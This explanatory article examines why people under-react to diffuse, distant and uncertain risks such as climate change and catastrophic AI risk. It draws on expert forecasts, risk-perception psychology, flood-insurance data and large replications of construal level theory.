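# Why people are slow to act on diffuse, distant and uncertain risks, and what this means for catastrophic risk from AI

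## What counts as a diffuse, distant or uncertain risk

Some dangers are spread thinly over very many people, are decades or continents away, or may never happen. Climate change is the standard example, and a catastrophe from artificial intelligence is a more recent one. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have long noticed that people do less about such dangers than about smaller ones that are close and vivid. Their explanations range from how the human brain evolved to the incentives governments face.

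The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert gave one of the best-known explanations in 2006, after a Los Angeles Times editor asked him why people were not more upset about global warming if it was as bad as Al Gore claimed. Gilbert argued that the brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks. In a talk transcribed on Amara, he lists them as "intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous". The newspaper published his answer to the editor on July 2, and his blog post *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006) reproduces it.

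According to Gilbert, a threat alarms people when someone intends it, when it offends their moral sense, when it is immediate, or when it arrives abruptly. People worry more about anthrax, for example, which kills roughly nobody each year, than about influenza, which kills a quarter to half a million. Changes in atmospheric chemistry provoke less moral outrage because no society has a moral rule about them. Immediacy matters because humans evolved the ability to respond to future dangers only recently. Abruptness matters because people put up with gradual changes that they would reject if they came all at once. Los Angeles residents grumbled through decades of slowly worsening traffic that they would never have accepted overnight.

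Gilbert's argument rests on intuition and anecdotes, and he cited no experiment. Terrorism and global warming differ on all four features, so comparing them cannot show which features matter. Readers objected within the week. One letter in the Los Angeles Times' *We are the villain* (2006) pointed out that Europeans paid more than twice the American price for petrol, bought economical cars and drove less. Another said that global warming does have a villain, ourselves. The point about Europe is the stronger objection, since brains that evolved the same way everywhere cannot by themselves explain why countries behave differently. The editor had also remarked that people quit smoking and save for retirement. Gilbert conceded that people can act on the far future but thought the ability unreliable, which makes his argument a claim about degree. He said little about likelihood, beyond assuming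 that a flooded lower Manhattan was more probable than another shoe bomb.

### Three properties

A risk is diffuse when its causes or its harm spread over so many people that nobody stands out as culprit or victim. In a city, for example, each driver adds a little exhaust and each resident loses a little health, though the harm is immediate and there is no real doubt about it. A 2012 post on Columbia University's State of the Planet blog, summarizing Gilbert's argument, similarly describes climate change as something that "lacks agency" and emerges from "nebulous interactions".

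A risk is distant when the harm will come much later or far away. If a pension scheme will run out of money in thirty years, the risk is distant, even though it is almost certain and the scheme has a list of everyone who will lose money. How remote a danger feels is a separate matter, which psychologists call psychological distance.

A risk is uncertain when the harm may not happen. A fire in one's own kitchen this year is uncertain, but neither diffuse nor distant. Some uncertain risks have a small, known probability, while others have an unknown one. Insurers have records of how many kitchens burn, so a householder can look up the odds. There are no such records for an event that has never occurred, and people argue about the probability itself.

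### Catastrophic risk from AI

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that misuse of AI systems, or loss of human control over them, causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Misuse includes building a biological weapon with a model's help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs are also harms of AI, but on their own they don't count as catastrophic risk.

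The risks from climate change and AI are diffuse, distant and uncertain, to different degrees. Almost everyone who burns fuel contributes to climate change, and almost everyone stands to suffer from it. Some of the harm has already happened, but much of the worst is decades away. There is far more uncertainty about how bad climate change will be than about whether it is happening.

AI risk is diffuse in its victims, who would be just as numerous, but much less so in its causes, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, read one another's reasons anonymously and then revised their ratings. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose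 AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Misuse would also involve a villain, which Gilbert found missing from global warming.

Experts disagree about how distant the danger is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel of experts forecast when AI would outperform a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought this had an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether artificial general intelligence, there meaning AI better at science than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about, and about 42% agreed.

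AI differs most from climate change on probability. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their answers clustered around 10%. This agreement is weak evidence of the actual probability, because the models are probably repeating published human estimates.

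Individual insiders differ as much. An endnote to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of their figures:

- Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, with no date attached.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, on condition that there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

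These are answers to three different questions, so averaging them would not be meaningful. Definitions of catastrophe vary too. Saeri and colleagues use a threshold far below extinction, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On that definition, their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new safeguards.

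In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of concerned experts began with a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. A sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate prediction), began with 0.12%. Debate did little to narrow the gap. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) offer a reason in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a long-running interview podcast, and found that guests with opposing views on existential risk disagreed about forecasts and causes, but rarely about present facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology in much the same way, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast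 is a narrow sample, but if the finding holds more widely, better data about current systems will help resolve the disagreement only to the extent that it bears on those forecasts.

Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. This may mean that learning about AI safety makes people more concerned, or that concerned people read more about it. A survey with a response rate of about 10% cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

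### Expected loss, and when doing little is reasonable

To say that a risk gets too little attention, we need some idea of how much it deserves. A rough standard is expected loss, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that falls from ladders kill 200 people in a country every year, one at a time, and that a disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking in any year would kill ten million. The expected loss from ladders is 200 deaths a year, while the expected loss from the disaster is 10,000,000 × 1/10,000, or 1,000 deaths a year, even though in almost every year the disaster kills nobody. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks in this way and to spend effort in proportion.

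The same calculation can be done for AI, though the inputs are very uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert forecast a 0.08% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid. A tenth of humanity is somewhat over 800 million people, so the expected loss is roughly 640,000 deaths in the slow case and 8 million in the rapid one. At the yearly toll Gilbert quoted, influenza kills one to two million people over four years, so by this standard AI ranks below influenza if progress is slow and well above it if progress is rapid. The result also depends on whether the mean or the median forecast is used, since the 16.2% mean among AI researchers implies an expected loss about three times that of their 5% median. Expected loss also gives no extra weight to a harm from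 which nobody can recover.

Even where the expected loss is plainly large, people who do little about a risk are not necessarily making a mistake, because they may doubt the harm. In Field's survey, 43% of the experts thought catastrophic risks from AI were overstated, and someone who agrees and does nothing is at least acting consistently.

Action may also cost too much or achieve too little. If no known measure would cut the chance of the ten-million-death disaster by more than 1%, acting on it would save at most ten expected lives a year, while a ladder-safety campaign that halves the accidents would save a hundred. Spending in proportion to expected harm would still put more money into the disaster, where it would save fewer lives. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who risk entrenching ineffective measures if they act early and leaving society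 exposed if they wait for proof.

Others may also be better placed to act. A member of the public cannot inspect a model or halt its training, and may sensibly leave that to regulators. But Saeri and colleagues point out that the people with the most responsibility are not the people with the most to lose, and so have weak incentives to act.

A fair test of whether people are slow to act would look for people who accept that a danger is real and could take a worthwhile step against it, but do not. Such evidence is harder to find than a low figure in an opinion poll.

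### Five responses to a risk

Polls and experiments also measure different things under similar names. Belief means thinking a risk is real. Concern means worrying about it, and priority means ranking it above other problems. Support means backing a policy against it, and action means giving up money, time or effort to address it.

American opinion on climate change shows how much belief in a risk, worry about it and the priority people give it can differ. Seven in ten Americans think global warming is happening, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a summary of a national survey by the science-education nonprofit NCSE. Gallup found in March 2026 that 44% worry "a great deal" about it, as reported in Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American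 Mind* reports that 49% of registered voters want global warming to be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress, but 1% call it their most important voting issue, which ranks it 17th out of 25. Voters can call many issues a high priority but only one the most important, so the choice of question affects how much Americans appear to care about the climate.

The responses also change separately. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) reports a test of 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most (2.6%), and stirring up negative emotion raised willingness to share information the most (12.1%). The researchers measured action with an online task, described in *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*,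 that tests how much effort people will put in to help the environment, in this case by planting trees. None of the interventions increased that effort, and several reduced it.

The same message can affect two responses in opposite ways. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (2026) covers three messages about what other people do or think. One of them, the "Work-Together" message, made people more willing to post about climate change but less willing to do the work of planting trees, so counting only posts would have made it look like a success.

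Researchers who study opinion about AI can also confuse one kind of response with another. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues took this as a sign that AI researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. But their question measured priority, and that conclusion is about belief. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance, the median in the 2023 survey, and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues fairly object that the 2023 survey required a single probability, which hid how unsure the respondents were. Their own 3% has a similar weakness, because it depends on how they sorted the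 answers. They counted malicious use (11%) and alignment and control (4%) separately, and some of the people in those groups may have had a catastrophe in mind.

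## Why risks known only from description cause little alarm

Climate scientists worry more about global warming than most of the public does, although anyone can read their figures. The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) explained this difference in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. She argued that people who believe a danger is real protect themselves when they feel worried about it, and that statistics rarely make people feel worried.

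### Risk as feelings

In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), the economist George Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues pointed out that nearly all theories of choice assumed that people estimate how likely and how desirable each outcome is, then combine the estimates to reach a decision. They proposed that the emotions people feel while deciding also affect the choice, and that these emotions often diverge from people's own estimates of the risk.

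Weber traces the divergence to two ways of processing information. Associative processing is fast and automatic, as when someone who falls ill after a meal comes to dislike the food. Analytic processing applies rules, such as those of probability, that people have to learn and make an effort to use. When feelings and analysis disagree, people usually follow their feelings. People with phobias may know that avoiding what they fear does them no good and still be unable to stop. Weber argues that global warming produces the opposite mismatch, because people can accept the forecasts and feel no fear.

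Reports about "mad cow disease" frighten people more than reports that use its scientific name, although the possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same under either name. Other evidence is only correlational. In countries where people worry more about global warming, they are also more willing to pay extra for petrol if it would reduce the harm. Women worry more than men about financial risks, and they join voluntary pension plans in greater numbers and pay in more. But women also live longer on average, so they need larger pensions whether or not they worry.

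A direct test would be to raise people's worry and see whether they then do more. The experiment in 63 countries came close to this, but its message designed to stir up negative emotion did not get people to put more effort into planting trees. This means that frightening people a little is not a reliable way to make them act. The result does not refute Weber's account, because one short message may produce a much weaker feeling than a real danger does, and Weber had already allowed that worry might be necessary for action but not sufficient.

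### Choosing from description and from experience

People can learn about a risk from description, through facts and figures, or from experience, by living through events. For example, parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis read that up to 1 child in 1,000 gets a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Their doctor knows the same figures, but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure. Some parents decide against the vaccine after reading the figures, while doctors tend to recommend it strongly. Experience may not fully explain this difference, because doctors also consider public health.

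In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues removed such differences by using simple gambles. They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two options. Half read a description of each option, with its amounts and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, one for each option, and each click showed a random outcome from that option. These students could click as often as they liked, at no cost, before making a single choice for real money.

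In one problem, the students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average (a loss of 3.2 points). Of the students who read the description, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned the odds by clicking. Over six problems, the gap averaged 36 percentage points. Each difference was in the direction expected if people give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn by trying.

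Part of the reason is that the students stopped clicking after a median of 15 draws, and rare outcomes often fail to turn up in so few. In the problem with the large loss, 12 of the 25 students who clicked saw that loss less often than its probability implied. All 12 took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also counted for more than early ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while those in the first half predicted 59%.

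Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, later pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the 2004 figure. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a certain one, and much smaller when both options were risky. When people could decide how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

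Researchers still disagree about whether experience changes how people weigh rare events or simply shows them too few of these events. Wulff and colleagues looked at trials where people had seen outcomes about as often as the true probabilities implied, and a gap between choices from description and choices from experience remained in five of the six problems with enough data. But Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that the gap reversed once they controlled for sampling biases. The dispute matters less outside the laboratory, because people cannot experience a representative sample of catastrophes.

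These experiments fit Weber's account less well than they first seem to. The students who only read about the large loss were more cautious, but if descriptions caused little alarm, those students should have been less cautious. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, expect a parent who knows vaccine side effects only from reading to give them too much weight, and say that descriptions of the harm from second-hand smoke may have helped win support for smoking restrictions in the same way.

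Very few people, however, know a real danger from description alone, because they have usually also lived through years in which nothing bad happened. Hertwig and Wulff conclude that when warnings conflict with safe experience, the experience generally has more influence. A warning has the most effect when it comes before people start making choices, and less when it follows a run of safe ones. Even an early warning may become less effective as safe episodes accumulate. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that this is partly why early warnings about climate change achieved so little, and why workers who know that loud machinery can damage their hearing still work without protection.

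### Twenty quiet years

Most people have never seen a given rare danger cause harm. Suppose a harm has a 1% chance of occurring each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. A person then has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of not seeing it in 20 years. It takes about 69 years for the chance of having seen it to reach 50%.

People who do see the harm are misled in the other direction. If 1,000 people live for 20 years in 1,000 different places, each with this 1% annual chance, on average about 818 of them see nothing, 165 see the harm once and 17 see it more than once. Someone who has seen it once in 20 years has experienced a rate of 5% a year, five times the true figure. Nobody experiences a rate of 1%, because that would require a fifth of an event. Experience therefore makes most people too relaxed and a few too frightened, even if everyone reasons correctly from what they have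 seen.

The problem gets worse as the danger gets rarer. If a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking each year, like the one used earlier to illustrate expected loss, more than 99% of 80-year lifetimes would pass without it. People could not learn to be more careful from human extinction, because no one would survive it.

Professional experience is only a partial remedy. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that if the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes seizures in 2 children out of every 10,000, a doctor has to give 3,466 doses to have an even chance of seeing one such seizure, and about 23,000 to be 99% sure of seeing one.

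Nearly 800,000 people live in the highest-risk zone around Mount Vesuvius, despite volcanologists' warnings and offers of cash to move away. The volcano last erupted in March 1944, so most of them have never seen an eruption. Hertwig and Wulff roughly model their confidence with a rule devised by the mathematician Laplace. Under this rule, after *n* quiet days in a row, the chance that the next day will be quiet is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For someone who has lived there for 20 years, or about 7,300 days, that chance is more than 0.999.

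The resident is right to be confident about tomorrow. But under the same rule, the chance that the next *m* days will all be quiet is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is only about a half for another 20 years. The rule is crude and ignores geology, so this is not a serious forecast, but it shows that the same quiet record can justify ignoring a danger today without justifying living beside it for decades.

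Successful prevention also leads to years in which people see little of the danger. Because vaccination worked, few parents today have seen measles, and some may conclude that the disease is nothing to worry about. Hertwig and Wulff call this the "curse of success". They think it may have contributed to vaccine hesitancy, and note that there were 364,808 recorded measles cases in the first half of 2019, the most since 2006.

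### After a flood

When a rare event does happen, it alarms people for a while. American flood insurance is a good example. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy from a federal programme. The government sets the price by flood zone and does not raise it after a flood. Public maps show each property's zone. The riskiest zones make up the "100-year flood plain", where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year, so a homeowner at its edge faces the odds worked through above.

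*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) tracks the number of flood insurance policies per person in communities across the United States before and after large floods. The number rose by 8% in the year of a flood and was up 9% a year later, so a town with 100 policies before the flood would have about 109 at the peak. The increase then shrank, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The year in which a flood strikes a given town is close to random, so the flood very probably caused the increase.

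A new flood adds little information to a town's decades of flood records. Gallagher simulated homeowners who estimated their risk from the whole record since 1958, and the changes in their estimates could not reproduce the sharp rise and steady fall in insurance take-up after a flood. Real homeowners also responded to floods that gave them little information about their own risk. In towns that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded town, take-up rose by about a third as much as in the flooded town, whether or not the two towns had similar flood histories.

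These results fit the availability heuristic described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman: people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples. A flood last spring, or one on the local news, comes to mind more easily than one from thirty years ago. But Gallagher points out that homeowners might instead be reasoning properly from too little information, if they count only the floods since they moved in. Insurance take-up fell back faster in towns with growing populations, which have more newcomers, and this supports that explanation. The evidence is mixed, though, because counties with many people moving in did not respond significantly differently from counties with few.

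People may cope better with evidence that arrives close together. In an article for the London School of Economics, Gallagher (2014) contrasts the floods, which were spread over several decades, with a study of responses to new cancer cases that all occurred within three years. A model in which people use all the information they have could explain how beliefs changed in the cancer study.

Buying insurance after a flood is not obviously an overreaction. Insurance costs most homeowners 30–40% more than their expected damage, so someone who could afford the loss may reasonably go without, but most economists who have studied the question think too few people have cover. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2024) cites estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties are uninsured. If so, a flood may briefly push many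 homeowners towards a sensible decision, which they then abandon as they forget. Others, in dry towns that happen to share a news channel with flooded ones, may be buying cover they do not need.

Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns after a severe collision. Their risky driving increased again in the third month, though not to its old level. Communities forget as well. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) studied the flood history of 1,300 settlements and found that after moving to safer ground, people began returning to the river in the second generation. The effects of some experiences last longer, however. People who lived through the Great Depression took fewer financial risks afterwards, perhaps because people who avoid a risk never have the good experiences that would reassure them.

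### When unusual weather becomes normal

Weber ended the 2006 paper by suggesting that growing personal evidence of the damage would eventually teach people to worry about global warming, though perhaps too late. This assumes that people will notice the evidence. Gradual change may not produce anything as obvious as a flood, and people's idea of normal may change along with the conditions. Researchers call this change in what seems normal a shifting baseline, a term conservationists had already used for the decline of fish stocks and wildlife.

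Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly people's baseline for normal temperatures shifts. From 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, they counted how many in each county and week were about the weather. They used this number to measure how remarkable people found the temperature. Some counties had warmed or cooled much more than others since the 1980s, so they could compare places where a temperature was newly unusual with places where it had been common for years.

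People tweeted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual, but the effect wore off after about five years of repeated exposure. They seem to judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier.

People who judge the weather against only the past few years barely notice steady warming. Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C every year and its residents compare each year with the weather four years earlier. Every year feels 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after 80 years, when the town has warmed by 4°C. Moore and colleagues applied their estimates of the baseline people use to climate projections with very high emissions, and found that people would perceive only slight warming throughout the century. In about a quarter of years, the weather would seem cooler than normal.

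People still mind extreme temperatures after they stop being surprised by them. Moore and colleagues tested whether people stop mentioning the temperature because they have adapted to it, by measuring the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperature.

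Tweets are a limited measure of concern, because a person can stop commenting on warm winters and still believe in climate change, worry about it and vote accordingly. In a preliminary analysis, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how unusual a county's recent weather was by the shifting standard, but they call for further work on the connection. Their estimates were less precise for hot weather than for cold, and their method covers only average temperatures. Storms, droughts, wildfires and floods may be harder to get used to, although the insurance records suggest that people forget floods too.

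If people overlook gradual change, it may help to present it as something that either happens or does not. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). Some participants saw a chart of rising temperatures, while others saw a chart of whether a lake had frozen each winter. The two charts reflected equivalent trends, but participants who saw the lake chart rated the impact of climate change 0.4 standard deviations higher, which is between the usual thresholds for a small effect (0.2) and a large one (0.8). Follow-up experiments suggested that the yes-or-no chart worked by creating an illusion of a sudden shift. Participants rated perceived impact, which is closer to belief or concern than to action, so it is too early to expect such charts to change what people do.

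### Dread and unfamiliarity

People fear nuclear power even though hardly anyone has lived through a reactor accident, so they do not worry only about what they have experienced. The psychologist Paul Slovic's research explains this fear. Weber's paper reproduces a map that Slovic published in 1987, which places 81 hazards according to how people rated them on 15 characteristics. Slovic used factor analysis, which looks for ratings that tend to rise and fall together, and found that two underlying factors explained much of the variation.

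Slovic called one factor "dread risk". It is high for hazards that people feel unable to control and that could be catastrophic, such as nuclear weapons fallout, reactor accidents and nerve gas. The other, "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood or hard to detect. Radiation and some chemicals can kill people who never knew they were exposed, and when Slovic mapped these hazards, nobody could foresee the consequences of DNA technology. Many studies in several countries have since found the same two factors.

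Familiarity lowers perceived risk. According to Weber, this helps explain why technical experts judge nuclear power to be much less dangerous than the public does. It also helps explain why the public is calm about climate change. People who imagine global warming as a slow change in average temperature and rainfall are imagining something familiar, and they may think they can control their exposure to it. Weber's example is moving from Miami to Vancouver. Only abrupt, catastrophic climate change, or the thought of hardship for future generations, has much potential to arouse dread.

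Slovic's findings are limited because they come from ratings. Respondents judged hazards from brief labels, such as "nuclear power", that seldom included any information about probability. They had to fill in the rest from memory or news coverage, so a hazard that few people have experienced can still come easily to mind. And because the characteristics within a factor tend to occur together, we cannot tell from the ratings alone which of them causes the fear.

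Dread can also be reasonable. A technology's death toll so far is a poor measure of its danger if its worst possible accident has not yet happened. People who fear the technology more than its record warrants may be giving too much weight to a small probability, a tendency discussed in a later section, or they may have noticed that the record is too short to judge the danger by.

People can become very worried about a danger they have only heard about if it seems catastrophic, uncontrollable and strange, which limits Weber's claim that statistics rarely make people worry. They are least likely to worry when a danger develops slowly out of something familiar, like the weather, and they have years of safe experience to weigh against the warning. Advanced AI has some features of each kind of danger. It is new and potentially uncontrollable, which should frighten the public, but many people now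 use it every day without coming to harm.

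## Psychological distance: the theory and its largest test

Weber explained inaction by what people feel about a danger. Another popular explanation is how far away the danger seems. Construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman began publishing on in 1998, holds that people think more abstractly about things that feel distant, and that this changes what they choose. Many researchers use it to explain why so few people act on climate change. In April 2026, a group of 78 laboratories published the largest test of the theory's first claim, that distance makes thinking more abstract, and found very little effect.

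### From distance to choice

Suppose someone has agreed to help a friend move house. According to the theory, a year ahead they will think of it as helping a friend, and the night before they will think of carrying boxes up three flights of stairs. A construal is the way a person represents something in their mind, and in *Temporal Construal* (2003) Trope and Liberman call the first of these a high-level construal and the second a low-level one. A high-level construal keeps only the features that make the event what it is. The person would still be helping a friend if there were only two flights of stairs, but not if the friend hired a removal firm instead.

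The move can be distant in four ways. It may be a year off (time) or in another city (place), the person moving may be a stranger (social distance), or the move may depend on a job application succeeding (likelihood). Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, argued that people measure all four distances from themselves in the here and now, and that all four have similar effects on how abstractly people think and on what they predict, prefer and do.

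Trope and Liberman suggest that this way of thinking began as a sensible habit. People usually learn the details of an event only when it is near, and can often put off deciding until then, so they get used to thinking about the far future in general terms. The habit persists even when they already know the details of a distant event. In *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) describe another advantage of abstract ideas: they still apply when circumstances change. For example, a request to play some music makes sense almost anywhere, but a request to "play a CD" makes sense only where there are CDs.

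Because distance changes what people have in mind, a distant event's main purpose should count for more in their choices and its incidental details for less. In one experiment, Trope and Liberman offered people a choice between a radio with good sound and a poor built-in clock and one with poor sound and a good clock. People preferred good sound more strongly when choosing for the more distant future. By the same logic, people should find it easier to promise help with a move next year than with one tomorrow.

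Distance can therefore make an option either more or less attractive. This separates the theory from discounting, in which a benefit counts for less the later it comes.

### How the theory would explain inaction

Applied to a threat such as climate change, the theory gives an explanation in four steps:

1. The harm feels distant, because it will come later, elsewhere, to other people, or perhaps not at all.
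2. People therefore think about it abstractly, for example as "environmental damage" and not as water in their own kitchen.
3. Abstract thoughts arouse little emotion and do not bring any particular action to mind.
4. So people do little.

According to *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, many researchers accept the first and last steps, and they often recommend making climate change feel closer.

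The third step is less certain than it seems. Trope and Liberman accept that emotional appeal usually comes from concrete features, but they do not think distance always weakens it. When they asked people to choose a film to put themselves in a good mood, people gave more weight to how funny the film was if they would be watching it later rather than sooner, because humour was what served their goal.

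The theory can also predict that people will favour action. If distance makes an action's purpose count for more and its details for less, people should be keen on emissions cuts that are far off, such as a pledge for 2050, because the purpose is to prevent a disaster and higher bills are a detail. They should become reluctant as the bills approach. The prediction therefore depends on whether the remedy is distant or only the threat.

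### How psychologists measure abstraction

To test the second step, researchers need to measure how abstractly someone is thinking. The most widely used measure is the Behavior Identification Form, which the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989 to study lasting differences between people. It lists 25 everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each, one about how people do it and one about why. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". The score is the number of "why" descriptions a person chooses.

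Liberman and Trope used 19 of the items in 1998. They asked 32 people to imagine doing the activities either tomorrow or next year, and those who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions. The effect was 0.92 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the "next year" group scored higher than about 82% of the "tomorrow" group. In 2006, Fujita and colleagues asked 68 students in New York to imagine moving to a flat either less than 3 miles away or across the country, near Los Angeles. The effect was 0.55 standard deviations.

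Both figures are imprecise because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.18 to 1.66, from less than a small effect to a very large one.

In 2015, Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers and found that psychological distance had a reliable, medium-sized effect on how abstractly people think, and on the judgments and choices that are supposed to follow from abstract thinking. Distance in time affected abstraction with an effect size of about 0.49.

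### Doubts about the early evidence

An average of many experiments can be misleading if the experiments are small and journals prefer positive results. When the true effect is small, a small experiment gives a statistically significant result only if chance exaggerates the effect. If researchers publish the exaggerated results and leave the rest unpublished, the published average will be too high.

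Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood addressed this worry in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, although Ledgerwood had also co-written the 2015 analysis. They registered their methods in advance and tested 485 students in a laboratory, asking them to pick out the date one day or one year ahead and then spend a minute imagining their life at that time. Students who imagined next year chose an average of 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.6 for those who imagined tomorrow. The effect size was 0.28, a little over half the 2015 figure. Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished 2009 experiment that found a small effect in the opposite direction (−0.18). It had 897 participants, more than all the other experiments on their list combined.

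Other checks were less favourable to the theory. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) closely repeated two experiments on likelihood, with 115 and 120 people instead of the original 20 and 34, and found no effect. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), reported that 19 of 20 randomly chosen studies of the theory failed to replicate with two and a half times as many participants. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the 2015 data in 2024, correcting for selective publication, and estimated that the effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero.

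### The 2026 test

The largest test is *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026). It is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study plan before the researchers collected any data. The analysis covered answers from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the near or distant version of one of four experiments, and the participant then filled in the Behavior Identification Form.

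The experiments on time and place copied the 1998 and 2006 originals as closely as possible. In Gothenburg, for instance, participants imagined a new home either just outside the city or just outside Kiruna, more than 1,200 km away. Calderon and colleagues found no suitable originals for social distance or likelihood, so they adapted the same designs. For social distance, a 24-year-old British woman might imagine the activities of Hannah, who is 26 and shares her interests, or of Paul, who is 44 and does not. For likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend who had either a 95% or a 5% chance of getting a job and having to move.

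In the table, a positive number means that distance made people choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts. Sánchez and colleagues list the earlier experiments on social distance and likelihood.

| Distance | Near and distant versions | Effect in an early experiment | Effect in 2026 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.92 (32 people) | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
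| Place | Home city or a remote city in the same country | 0.55 (68 people) | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | Someone similar or dissimilar | 0.68 (34 people) | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | 95% or 5% chance | 0.84 (26 people) | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and it was less than a tenth the size of the original effect. People who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, while people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. Detecting a difference this small reliably would take almost 5,000 participants, and the median earlier experiment had about 70. An experiment with 70 participants has about a 5% chance of detecting it, which is no better than the usual rate of false alarms when there is no effect.

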